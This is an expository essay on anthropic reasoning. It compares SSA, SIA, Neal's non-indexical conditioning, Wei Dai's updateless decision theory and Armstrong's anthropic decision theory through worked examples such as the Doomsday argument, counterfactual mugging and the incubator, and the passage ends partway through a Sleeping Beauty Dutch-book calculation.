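The best-known argument of this kind concerns human extinction. According to Neal, you are roughly the 60 billionth human ever born. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and you gave the smaller total a probability of 10% before considering your birth rank. Exactly one person has that rank on either hypothesis, so under SSA, with humans as the reference class, the likelihoods of your having it are 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion. Your birth rank is therefore a thousand times as likely under the smaller total, which raises your probability for that total from 10% to about 99%.

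Under SIA you remain at 10%, because the larger total also gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist. Pust rejects this cancellation.

Neal calls the Doomsday argument absurd, mainly because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. Carlsmith gives an example. God tosses a coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, or ten humans on tails. You find that you are human. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11. SSA also gives 1/11 if your reference class includes chimpanzees, because humans are a tenth of the class on heads and all of it on tails. If the class contains only humans, SSA gives 1/2, and the facts about the coin and the animals don't determine which class to use.

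Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, since reasonable people may differ on both. Neal answers that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world. He also shows that people who use different classes can disagree even when they share all their evidence. Suppose that one theory predicts ten humans and one Martian, another predicts one of each, and every Martian has a human partner. If a human who has a partner includes only humans in her reference class, she will favour the second theory by ten to one, because only one human in ten has a partner under the first. Her Martian partner, who includes only Martians, stays at even odds because he was certain to have a partner under either theory. They would agree if both used a class that included humans and Martians. With SIA, both stay at even odds whichever class they use.

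### Carlsmith's defence of SIA

Carlsmith concludes that SIA is the better rule and that we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher as one of its drawbacks. He points out that SSA is presumptuous too. With a million people in B instead of ten, SIA makes you almost certain of B in the dark, while SSA makes you almost certain of A once you have seen red. The Doomsday argument is an example of the certainty SSA produces. An objection to extreme confidence based on armchair reasoning therefore counts against both rules.

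He thinks SSA's version is worse, because it extends to events that haven't happened yet. Suppose you are the only person in existence and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy. You firmly resolve to create a trillion people if the boulder doesn't swerve. Under SSA you should now expect it to swerve, because if it doesn't, you will turn out to have been one person in a trillion. Under SIA, your resolution gives you no reason to expect this, although SIA can still favour theories with many people like you.

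Bostrom hoped to avoid both extremes by letting the reference class depend on what you know. While you are in the dark, it contains people in the dark, and after you see red, it contains only people in red rooms. This keeps the probability of A at 1/2 throughout. But the same choice of class would also keep it at 1/2 when A has ten red rooms, a case where Bostrom agrees that the colour should count as evidence. He would have to use a different class for each case to get the answers he wants.

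Carlsmith also says that you shouldn't be certain of SIA, so you need not be as confident as the philosopher. More seriously, he concedes that SIA makes you certain there are infinitely many observers like you, if you gave that any chance at all, and then has no clear way to compare one infinite world with another. He points out that expected utility theory and some views in population ethics have similar trouble with infinities and remain useful. That is a reason not to discard SIA immediately, but it doesn't settle what the philosopher should believe about an infinite universe.

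### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal thinks that both rules are ad hoc, and that the puzzles arise because people use too little of their evidence. You know not only that somebody is in a dark room, but also that you remember a particular childhood, for instance, and hold particular opinions. Neal proposes conditioning on all of this, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists", which leaves out the information that this person is you. He calls the method full non-indexical conditioning, because philosophers call words such as "I" and "now" indexicals.

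This gives a different result from bare exclusion, despite sounding similar, because the descriptions of A and B don't say what anybody remembers. Suppose that each observer independently has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. The probability that someone has them is ε in A and 1 − (1 − ε)^10, which is almost exactly 10ε, in B. The probabilities of A and B are then 1/11 and 10/11, as under SIA. If you see red, only one person in B could match your experience, so the likelihood is ε in both worlds and each gets 1/2, also as under SIA.

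Neal uses his recruitment example to show how leaving out evidence changes the result. The experiment may have any number of subjects from 1 to 20, all equally probable at first. You toss a coin three times and record heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject having recorded this sequence, twenty subjects become about seven times as probable as one. If you condition on all your memories, twenty subjects become twenty times as probable as one, the same ratio you would get from your chance of being recruited.

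The method depends on people being different. If all the observers in A and B were exact copies of you, ε would be 1, and someone would be certain to have your memories in either world. A and B would then each have probability 1/2, as under bare exclusion. Neal recommends considering only universes too small to be likely to contain two people with exactly the same memories. With that restriction, his method gives Beauty 1/3 if her wakings differ in some small detail. It leaves open what to believe if exact copies exist.

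When there are no duplicates, n(w) is never more than 1, so SIA gives the same update that Armstrong says you share with an outside observer. He adds that whether SIA then favours large populations depends on the prior. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and you think it equally likely that they all have life or that only one does. Finding that yours has life favours the first hypothesis by a trillion to one. But if each planet has an independent probability of 1/2 of having life, you learn nothing about the others from finding life on yours, and the expected number of planets with life rises by 1/2.

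Existing can even favour a theory with fewer inhabited worlds. Suppose one theory predicts a million inhabited worlds and makes life likely on planets like ours, while another predicts a hundred billion but makes life on planets like ours unlikely. Your existence favours the first theory. In a similar example from Armstrong, updating on your existence lowers the expected number of inhabited worlds from about fifty billion to about ten billion. The Presumptuous Philosopher's trillion-to-one odds therefore depend on starting with equal confidence in two theories that give someone like you very different chances of existing. Armstrong considers this prior odd, but a defender of the objection can reply that scientists might have good reasons to hold it.

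In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) think Neal's method is still too presumptuous. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She doesn't know the probability θ that life arises on a suitable planet, and she spreads her prior evenly over its possible orders of magnitude. Under Neal's method, a larger θ means more chances for someone with her memories to exist, so she ends up 99.9% sure that θ is above one in a thousand. She is therefore almost certain that the Milky Way has a great many planets with life, without ever having seen the sky.

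Their alternative, full indexical conditioning, takes the evidence to be that Alice exists and that she is the one selected from all the observers:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

In the three-world case, before you see a colour, this is ε × 1 for A and 10ε × 1/10 for B, which are equal. After you see red, it is ε for A and ε/10 for B, so A is ten times as probable as B. SSA gives the same answers, and Brewer and colleagues say that anyone who accepts their method also accepts SSA. In the jail cell, Alice can rule out only values of θ so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. But she also has to favour smaller populations, as in the Doomsday argument. If she were the last survivor of a catastrophe, she would have to treat being last as evidence that few people had lived before her, which Brewer and colleagues also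 accept.

Bringing back SSA also brings back the reference class problem, which they argue is only apparent. If Alice is Welsh, that is evidence that the Welsh are a large proportion of the people both in Britain and in the world. These conclusions are compatible, because the Welsh share of the world is the Welsh share of Britain multiplied by Britain's share of the world. They say any reference class will do if it is large enough for the question.

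This seems right when you want to know the proportions. It doesn't help with Carlsmith's chimpanzees, where heads and tails each already fix the number of humans and chimpanzees. If you select Alice from the humans, the probability of heads is 1/2, and if you select her from the humans and chimpanzees together, it is 1/11. Both answers are about the same coin, and it isn't clear whether a class has to include chimpanzees to be large enough for a question about a coin.

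## How does an updateless agent choose, and when would conditioning on its existence matter?

SIA, SSA and bare exclusion all discard worlds in which you don't exist. An updateless agent keeps those worlds at their original probabilities. In many cases it makes the same choices as an agent that applies bare exclusion, and a short proof shows where exceptions can arise.

### Dai's proposal

Anthropic puzzles led Wei Dai to UDT. In a comment under a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he calls anthropic reasoning his original reason for thinking in an "updateless" direction. Sleeping Beauty comes first in his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), well ahead of Newcomb's problem. The first link in that list is to something he wrote in 1997, when he was wondering how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. He published the theory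 in August 2009, and according to the *Timeline of decision theory* it didn't yet have its present name.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats each possible world as a program that may call the agent's decision algorithm, S. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X gets Y back and continues from there. The agent works out how each program would run for each possible output, then picks the output with the highest expected utility, without updating the probabilities it initially assigned to the programs.

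S's output can also affect a program that never calls S. The program might contain another routine that always gives the same answer as S, gives only the first digit of S's answer, or agrees with S on some inputs. S's output then determines what that routine returns too. Dai calls these effects logical consequences, and they explain how a choice can matter to someone who has only predicted it. He assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" for estimating them, but admits that reasoning under mathematical uncertainty is an open problem. People are worse off than his algorithm here because, as he later pointed out, they can't access their own source code.

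The 2009 version picks an output for one input at a time, which can fail when copies need to act differently. Suppose a machine creates two people who reason identically, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and rewards them only if exactly one of them presses a button. Neither can tell whether to press without knowing what the other will do. McAllister's version, which cites a correction that Dai published in 2010, chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. The mapping "press if the room is red and not if it is blue" wins the reward. The opposite mapping also wins, so the two people need the same way of breaking ties.

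### The formula

For most anthropic problems you can leave out the programs. You need a set of possible worlds with a prior P(w), a list of the situations in which you might have to choose, and the acts open to you in each. U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in world w if π is your policy. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

where the sum runs over all the worlds.

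This formula doesn't include your observations. They determine which of the policy's instructions you carry out now, but they don't change P. The utility of a world depends on the whole policy, including its instructions for situations that never arise in that world, so the formula can handle a predictor who rewards you for what you would have done.

U ranks worlds, not positions within them, so it has no obvious way to represent a preference for money going to you rather than your exact copy. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this as an unsolved problem, since people do seem to have such preferences. He also says he is no longer sure UDT is on the right track.

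### The counterfactual mugging

The standard case for choosing by policy comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted a few months before Dai's proposal. Omega, a completely honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

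| Policy | Tails (probability 1/2) | Heads (probability 1/2) | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying has an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950 under the prior, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that first conditions on tails sees only a certain loss of $100, so it refuses.

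According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of both CDT and EDT refuse, although they would have agreed to the deal before the toss. EDT followers refuse even though EDT favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Your paying is evidence about what Omega would have predicted, but the prediction earns you money only on heads, and you already assign heads zero probability.

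Nesov rules out the easier reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't be building a reputation. You hadn't heard of the game before the coin landed, so you couldn't have signed a contract that would penalise you for refusing. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so you can't count on another you collecting the $10,000.

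Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Paying costs you $100 on tails, so it is the better policy whenever it raises your chance of getting the $10,000 on heads by more than one percentage point.

One commenter under Nesov's post defends paying by asking you to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would have refused to pay $100 on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that if you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, you had better do X when Y happens. Another commenter replies that you aren't in that situation, because the coin has already landed tails and paying can't change that.

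This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem. Imagining that the coin had landed heads shows that a disposition to pay is valuable, which both sides can accept, but it doesn't show that you should pay once the coin has landed tails.

In a more familiar version from another comment, a sweepstakes company arrives at your house with its last two tickets, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people who replied thought you should pay him back. But Bob is a friend, and you might want him to do the same for you again, so the case includes reasons to pay that Nesov deliberately excluded.

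A further comment introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose you open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. If p is 50% and Omega steps out of the box, an updateless agent refuses to pay, although it can now see that No-mega isn't there. The agent's choice therefore depends heavily on its prior, and it can't use what it sees to correct a bad prior.

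### How a policy makes use of evidence

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Dai uses an urn to show that such a policy can reproduce ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. As each ball comes out, the agent states a probability that it is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, and it aims to maximise its expected score.

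Take its prediction for the second ball when the first was red, and call that prediction x. This part of the policy affects the score only when the first ball is red, which has probability 1/2. Four of the remaining nine balls are then red. The prediction therefore contributes

1/2 × [4/9 × log x + 5/9 × log(1 − x)]

to the expected score. The highest value comes at x = 4/9, which is also the probability you would reach by conditioning on the first draw. Conditioning would remove the cases that start with a white ball, along with the factor of 1/2 at the front. Neither makes any difference to which x is best.

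### When conditioning on existence changes nothing

The same reasoning applies to existence. Let E be the set of worlds in which you exist, and split the expected utility of a policy into two parts:

EU(π) = Σ (worlds in E) P(w) × U(w, π) + Σ (worlds outside E) P(w) × U(w, π)

Now suppose that your policy doesn't affect which worlds belong to E or what happens in the worlds outside E. By the second assumption, the second sum is the same for every policy, so you can replace it with a constant, K.

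Bare exclusion drops the second sum altogether and divides the first by P(E), the total prior probability of the worlds in which you exist:

EU(π | E) = [Σ (worlds in E) P(w) × U(w, π)] / P(E)

Combining the two equations gives

EU(π) = P(E) × EU(π | E) + K

By the first assumption, P(E) is also the same for every policy, and it is greater than zero. Multiplying every policy's value by the same positive number and then adding the same constant doesn't change the policies' order, so they rank the same under the prior as they do after you condition on your existence. An agent that applies bare exclusion and an updateless agent will therefore choose the same policy.

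Dai makes essentially this point about programs in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. If a program never calls S with the current input, and nothing in it depends logically on S's output, the agent can ignore that program when comparing outputs, without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others. The proof also works for evidence more detailed than existence. E is then the set of worlds in which somebody has your observations, and you compare policies that differ only in what they prescribe for someone with those observations.

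Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 10. If it draws 1 to 5, it creates you in a room with two doors and lets you open one of them. If it drew 1 or 2, there is $100 behind the left door, and if it drew 3 to 5, there is $60 behind the right door. If it draws 6 to 10, it creates nobody and gives $10 to a museum. You value a dollar for the museum as much as a dollar for yourself.

| Number drawn | Prior | After bare exclusion | Policy: open left | Policy: open right |
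|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $0 | $60 |
| 6 to 10 (nobody created) | 0.5 | 0 | $10 | $10 |

Opening the left door is worth 0.2 × $100 + 0.5 × $10 = $25 under the prior, and opening the right door is worth 0.3 × $60 + 0.5 × $10 = $23. After bare exclusion, the values are $40 and $36. The left door is better both times, but its lead grows from $2 to $4 because conditioning divides by P(E), which is 1/2. If the museum received $10 million instead, both prior values would rise by about $5 million and you would still open the left door.

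This is also why both procedures led you to buy the betting slip in the empty room.

### The two exceptions

If both assumptions hold, bare exclusion can't change your choice, so it can matter only when at least one of them fails.

Your policy might affect whether you exist. For example, somebody might create you only if they predict that you will press a certain button. E then contains different worlds for different policies. P(E) may also differ, in which case conditioning divides each policy's value by a different number. Even if P(E) stays the same, the excluded worlds no longer have to contribute the same amount to every policy's expected value.

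If your policy instead affects worlds where you don't exist, the second sum varies with the policy, and discarding it ignores part of what is at stake. The counterfactual mugging has this structure if E is the set of worlds in which Omega asks you for money. Omega doesn't ask on heads, but your policy determines whether you receive $10,000 there. In Nesov's story you do exist on heads, so the agent that refuses has conditioned on being asked, not on existing. But you could change the story so that you exist only on tails.

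Once you are in the room, you can't cause either exception, because you can't cause anything in a world where you never exist, and it is too late to prevent your own creation. Your choice can be connected to the exceptions only through something like a prediction, or through one of Dai's logical consequences. A defender of CDT can therefore accept the proof but deny that the exceptions give you any reason to act differently, because that connection isn't causal.

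The two procedures can still agree when there is an exception. If Omega offered only $50 on heads, the expected value of paying under the prior would be −$100 × 0.5 + $50 × 0.5, or −$25. An updateless agent would refuse to pay, and so would an agent that had conditioned on tails.

### Why the result doesn't cover SIA

The proof depends on bare exclusion rescaling all the surviving worlds by the same factor. SIA also multiplies each world's weight by the number of people in it who have your evidence, and this number can differ between surviving worlds.

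Suppose that in the example with the doors, the machine creates two people instead of one when it draws 3 to 5. They reason alike in identical rooms and share a single $60 prize if they open the right-hand doors. The total prize is the same as before, so the prior values are still $25 for left and $23 for right, and bare exclusion still gives $40 and $36. Under SIA, draws of 1 or 2 have a weight of 0.2 × 1 and draws of 3 to 5 have a weight of 0.3 × 2, so their probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. Opening the left door is now worth $25 and opening the right door $45, so an agent that uses SIA and then maximises the total prize opens the right door. Neither exception applies here, because your policy doesn't affect who exists or what the museum gets.

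The result also covers SIA when every surviving world has the same number of people with your evidence, because SIA then gives the same probabilities as bare exclusion. It covers SSA only when the share of observers with your evidence is the same in every surviving world. An updateless agent never reweights worlds as SIA or SSA does, but the number of people in a world can still affect the agent's choice through the utility it assigns to what happens to them.

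## Does an updateless agent still favour worlds with more observers?

When the machine with the two doors created two people on a draw of 3 to 5, an updateless agent still opened the left door, because the two people shared a single $60 prize. Suppose each of them gets $60 instead. Under the prior probabilities, the right door is worth 0.3 × $120 + 0.5 × $10 = $41 and the left door is still worth $25, so an agent that cares about the total prize money opens the right door. It has more to gain if the machine drew 3 to 5, though it is no more confident than before that this happened. An agent that cares about the average prize per person still values the right door at $23 and opens the left one.

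An updateless agent can therefore act as if it favoured worlds with more people, depending on what it values.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher as a wager

Wei Dai applied this idea to the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment in which SIA makes a philosopher almost certain of whichever theory implies more observers. In his version, theory T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as theory T1, and each theory has a prior probability of 1/2. You can run an experiment for one dollar to find out which is true. If you skip the experiment, you assume T2 and build a power plant based on it. The plant works if T2 is true, but blows up and kills someone if T1 is true.

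Everyone in your position reasons as you do, so they all follow the same policy, and there are a trillion times as many of them if T2 is true. Let D be the amount, in dollars, that it is worth paying to prevent one death. For every person who gains a dollar and causes a death under T1, a trillion people gain a dollar under T2. A total utilitarian adds up what happens to everyone, so for her the value of skipping the experiment, compared with running it, is proportional to

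1/2 × (1 − D) + 1/2 × 1,000,000,000,000

This is positive if D is less than a trillion and one dollars, so she skips the experiment. An average utilitarian divides by the number of people in each world, which gives 1/2 × (1 − D) + 1/2 × 1. This is positive only if D is less than $2, so she runs the experiment.

Updating and then considering only your own choice gives the same two limits. Under SIA, T1 has a probability of one in a trillion and one, so skipping is worthwhile if D is less than a trillion and one dollars. SSA and bare exclusion leave the probability of T1 at 1/2, so the limit is $2.

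Dai concludes that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. You ask whether saving a dollar for each of a trillion people can outweigh one death, instead of how confident you should be in T2. He compares this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's dilemma about whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people.

Given this connection, someone surer of SIA than of their ethics might conclude that small benefits to many people add up, while someone surer that nobody should risk a life to save a dollar might conclude that SIA is wrong, as one of Dai's readers did. Dai says he has gone back and forth between the two approaches. The reader's inference isn't quite fair to SIA, though, because a person who accepts SIA puts the chance that skipping the experiment kills someone at about one in a trillion, not the even chance given by the prior,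 and people take larger risks than that whenever they drive to the shops.

Dai also thinks that most people have some intuitions that fit total utilitarianism and others that fit average utilitarianism. This would explain why they find SIA plausible in some thought experiments and absurd in others.

### Armstrong's principles

Armstrong develops the idea into anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT. He leaves open what probability you should give to heads and starts only from what both sides accept: an outsider's probabilities for each world, the agent's utility function, the fact that the copies are identical, and expected utility theory for ordinary cases. To these he adds three principles.

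Under Armstrong's principle of anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. Beauty can therefore commit on Sunday to how she will bet on Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self to anything, because the drug will make her forget.

This principle doesn't help in the incubator, because nobody exists before the toss to make a commitment. Armstrong therefore adds the principle of irrelevant outside details. If identical agents face identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide the same way however the situation came about. The people in the incubator should then choose as if they were copies of an earlier person who had planned for them. To make this plausible, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty a second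 drug that erases her past before Monday but leaves her preferences and general knowledge intact. Someone then offers, for a fee, to restore her memories while she decides on a bet. It seems she shouldn't pay, because the memories contain nothing that would help her decide.

A critic could accept this about Beauty and still reject the principle. Beauty had a past and could have made a plan, even if she has forgotten it. A person the machine has just created never had that chance, and it isn't obvious that she should act on a plan nobody made. In the incubator, the argument for judging by the prior depends mostly on this principle.

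The last principle, irrelevant inside details, is needed only for selfish agents. Under it, agents should decide the same way in two situations if both allow the same combinations of everyone's decisions and each combination gives each agent the same utility in both. A causal decision theorist may object that this already treats other people's decisions as tied to her own. Armstrong replies that even she would want everyone else, including her own future copies, to follow the principle. That explains why selfish people might agree to it together, but not why any one of them should keep to it afterwards.

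### Pricing a ticket in the incubator

Suppose the incubator creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket at price x that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. What is the highest price they should pay, given that the two people created on tails will make the same decision?

A total utilitarian loses x on heads. On tails, two people each gain 1 − x. The expected value of buying is

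1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive if x is below 2/3. An average utilitarian divides the gain on tails between the two people, so for her the expected value is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

and she buys only if x is below 1/2.

Armstrong also considers an agent devoted to a single cause, who values money only for promoting that cause. Both people's winnings go to the same cause, so this agent pays up to 2/3, like the total utilitarian. Armstrong has a machine sell the tickets, because a total utilitarian would otherwise have to count the seller's profits too.

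| What the buyer cares about | Heads | Tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

If you were buying a ticket only for yourself, you would pay up to 2/3 under SIA and up to 1/2 under SSA, because those are their probabilities for tails. But the buyers in the table haven't updated, and they all give tails a probability of 1/2. Some pay more because there are two purchases if the coin lands tails.

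You therefore can't tell what a buyer believes from the price she will pay. Someone who follows SSA and counts both purchases will pay up to 2/3, and so will someone who follows SIA and counts only her own. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. Someone who follows SIA and also counts both purchases will pay up to 4/5, because she counts the second person twice.

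The average utilitarian's price also depends on how many other people exist. Suppose there are eight others whichever way the coin lands, and none of them can buy a ticket. The average gain on tails is then 2(1 − x)/10 and the average loss on heads is x/9, so she pays up to 9/14, or about 64 cents. As the number of other people grows, her price approaches 2/3. SSA also gives tails a probability of 9/14 if the reference class includes the same eight people. Armstrong suggests on these grounds that a reference class corresponds to the set of people an agent cares about. The choice of class looked arbitrary as part of a rule for forming beliefs, but nobody expects the facts about a coin to determine whose welfare an agent should care about.

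Average utilitarians also behave as if they accepted the Doomsday argument. Suppose there will be 200 billion humans in all, or 200 trillion if humanity survives some danger, each with probability 1/2. An average utilitarian can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives and one that pays $1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. She values the coin ticket about 500 times as much, because half of its expected payouts come in the smaller population, where a dollar raises the average a thousand times as much. She still gives survival a probability of 1/2, and Armstrong calls her apparent expectation of doom a quirk of her preferences.

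Armstrong says that ADT still works with infinitely many observers if the agent's utilities are bounded, whereas SIA fails when the expected number of observers is infinite. This doesn't help a total utilitarian, whose utility is unbounded, so she has much the same trouble with infinity as someone who accepts SIA.

### Agents who aren't identical

Anyone in the incubator can rely on the other person to decide as she does. To cover agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true when they both believe it and act on that belief. Two identical people who believe they will decide alike will do so, but if they believe they will decide differently, they will both act on that belief in the same way and make it false. An agent that follows ADT adopts a self-confirming linking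 with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the prior probabilities of the worlds.

Suppose the two people serve the same cause, but each has an independent even chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at an extra five cents. They can still correctly believe that they will decide alike if the price is below 2/3 of a dollar or more than five cents above that. At prices in between, they can't safely assume they will.

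Armstrong treats CDT as the special case in which each agent believes the other will choose as if their decisions were independent. When several linkings are possible, different agents may prefer different ones and would then need a way to divide the gains. He leaves that problem aside, so he doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory.

### The dispute about selfish agents

Selfish people are harder to deal with, because two identical people who each want everything for themselves want different things. In the version of ADT that first drew criticism, Armstrong argued that selfish people should pay up to 1/2 because their outcomes matched an average utilitarian's. On tails, for example, giving each person a dollar is worth one dollar to both a selfish person and an average utilitarian, but two dollars to a total utilitarian.

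The LessWrong user Beluga argued in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that selfish agents should pay up to 2/3. In the argument, each of the two cells contains a gnome before the toss. A gnome who sees a person appear in its cell adopts that person's goals. On tails, both gnomes see someone. On heads, each gnome has only a 1/2 chance of seeing someone. By ordinary conditioning, a gnome who sees a person should therefore give tails a probability of 2/3 and advise her to pay up to that price. She has the same goals as the gnome and no extra information, so it seems she should follow its advice.

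In the discussion below the post, Armstrong objected that the result depends on the gnome in the empty cell, and that without that gnome the advice would be to pay up to 1/2. Beluga replied that the gnomes would then be in the same position as the people, and nobody could learn anything from imagining them. Armstrong came to see that he had matched the selfish person's utilities with the average utilitarian's only in worlds where the selfish person exists, while an updateless agent also needs utilities for worlds where she doesn't exist.

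By 2017, Armstrong had distinguished two kinds of selfishness. Suppose the machine creates either Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal chances, and both on tails. If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about Beauty. If she is psychologically selfish, she also cares about Snow White in the world where only Snow White exists, because Snow White has exactly the same mind.

| World | Prior | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
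|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value of buying | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The columns differ only in the second row, the world without Beauty.

Beluga also set out the case for paying 1/2. A selfish person could say that she doesn't care about whoever would have been in her cell if the coin had landed the other way. She might pay in the counterfactual mugging, because the person who would get the $10,000 shares her past. But in the incubator she has no past to share with anyone. Another commenter pointed out that this view has the strange consequence that she would raise her price from 1/2 to 2/3 if you told her which cell she was in, even though the payoffs don't depend on the cell.

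Dai raised a different problem for the price of 1/2. Suppose somebody gathers a hundred people, tosses a coin, and tells 99 of them the true result and the other the opposite. You hear "heads". You would expect to pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if you average only over the people you might be, those who heard "heads", you will pay no more than 50 cents, because there are such people in both worlds. Armstrong replied that an average over all hundred people gives 99 cents, but Dai had asked about a selfish person, who has no reason to include the others. Physical selfishness does give 99 cents, because any particular person is 99 times as likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads.

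That seems a good reason to prefer the physical definition when people have histories that tell them apart. In the incubator, it is less clear what would make the only person on heads Beauty and not Snow White. If there is a fact about this, Beauty was half as likely to exist on heads as on tails, as SIA assumes. If whoever exists counts as Beauty, she was bound to exist, as SSA assumes. For selfish people, then, the old dispute remains, but it is now about personal identity. Armstrong would prefer to start from what an agent wants and infer which people count as the same person for that agent. The Presumptuous Philosopher would still have to choose a definition. Armstrong writes that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, but by his own definitions this is true only of a psychologically selfish one.

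### Do values settle everything?

One of Dai's critics thought that some anthropic problems must have definite answers regardless of what you value. If you took part in many copying experiments, you would see each result with some frequency, and the critic wanted to know what it would be.

Dai replied that anyone outside the experiment can already work out who will remember what. Suppose that in each round a machine makes two copies of you, and the three of you are labelled A, B and C. Each guesses whether he is A and then learns the answer. The machine deletes B and C and starts the next round with A. After a hundred rounds, the only survivor remembers having been A every time. Yet if each correct guess earns a cake, guessing "not A" earns twice as many as guessing "A", so the frequency the survivor remembers would be a bad guide to how to bet.

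The critic called this cheating, because deleting people changes the frequencies. If you count everyone who learns a label, a third of them learn "A". The objection is reasonable, but the critic had to decide whose observations to count to get a single frequency, and Dai could do the same arithmetic. They still disagreed about whether there is a further fact about what you should expect to see. The critic pointed out that ordinary coin tosses, which also split observers on some views of physics, do produce stable frequencies.

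Armstrong offers a way to make "what you should expect" precise in *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*. You state a probability p for an event, and pay a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. With only one of you, you minimise your expected penalty by stating your real probability. If several copies state p, somebody has to decide how to combine their penalties. For tails in the incubator, averaging them gives

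1/2 × p² + 1/2 × (1 − p)²

which is lowest at p = 1/2, as under SSA. Adding them gives

1/2 × p² + 1/2 × 2(1 − p)²

which is lowest at p = 2/3, as under SIA. On this account, even the aim of having accurate beliefs doesn't favour either answer until you say whose errors count and how. Someone in one of the rooms could object that she makes only one forecast and wants only that one to be accurate. But her own penalty still has to be averaged over the situations she might be in, and SIA and SSA weight those situations differently.

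Others don't let ethics settle belief. Carlsmith, who defends SIA, says that when he wonders whether the universe contains vast numbers of copies of him, he is asking what is true, not which choices would have the highest stakes. He thinks you could demand better odds on a coin toss because a copy of you will take the same bet, yet leave the room still thinking that the coin is as likely to show heads as tails. He also asks how you could know which commitments to make without some probabilities to start from.

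ADT answers that last question, since it uses the prior probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong argues that the usual betting arguments for having probabilities don't favour either SIA or SSA until you add an assumption about how much copies care about each other, so probability may be the wrong tool for these problems. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* acknowledges a possible reply, that such arguments constrain behaviour and not belief. If so, there may still be a right answer about what to believe, and Carlsmith can look for other reasons to prefer SIA, such as the agreement it produces between you and an outsider who knows everything you know.

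## Do betting arguments show that updating on existence is a mistake?

Some writers draw a stronger conclusion from betting arguments than Armstrong does. They say you shouldn't update on your existence if doing so makes you accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a diachronic Dutch book when the bookmaker offers the bets at different times.

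### A bet on Sunday and a bet at each waking

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes its main example from a 2010 paper by R. A. Briggs. Scientists toss the coin on Sunday and offer Sleeping Beauty one bet before she goes to sleep and another each time she wakes. In the table, ε is a small positive amount, such as a cent.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
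| Waking bet, each time | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |
| Number of wakings | 1 | 2 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

The Sunday bet looks good, because it is worth 1/2 × (15 + 2ε) + 1/2 × (−15 + ε) = 3ε/2. Suppose that on waking she uses SIA, which gives tails a probability of 2/3, and follows EDT. She is sure that she will choose the same way at both wakings, so she expects to win twice if the coin landed tails. For her, accepting the waking bet is worth

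1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

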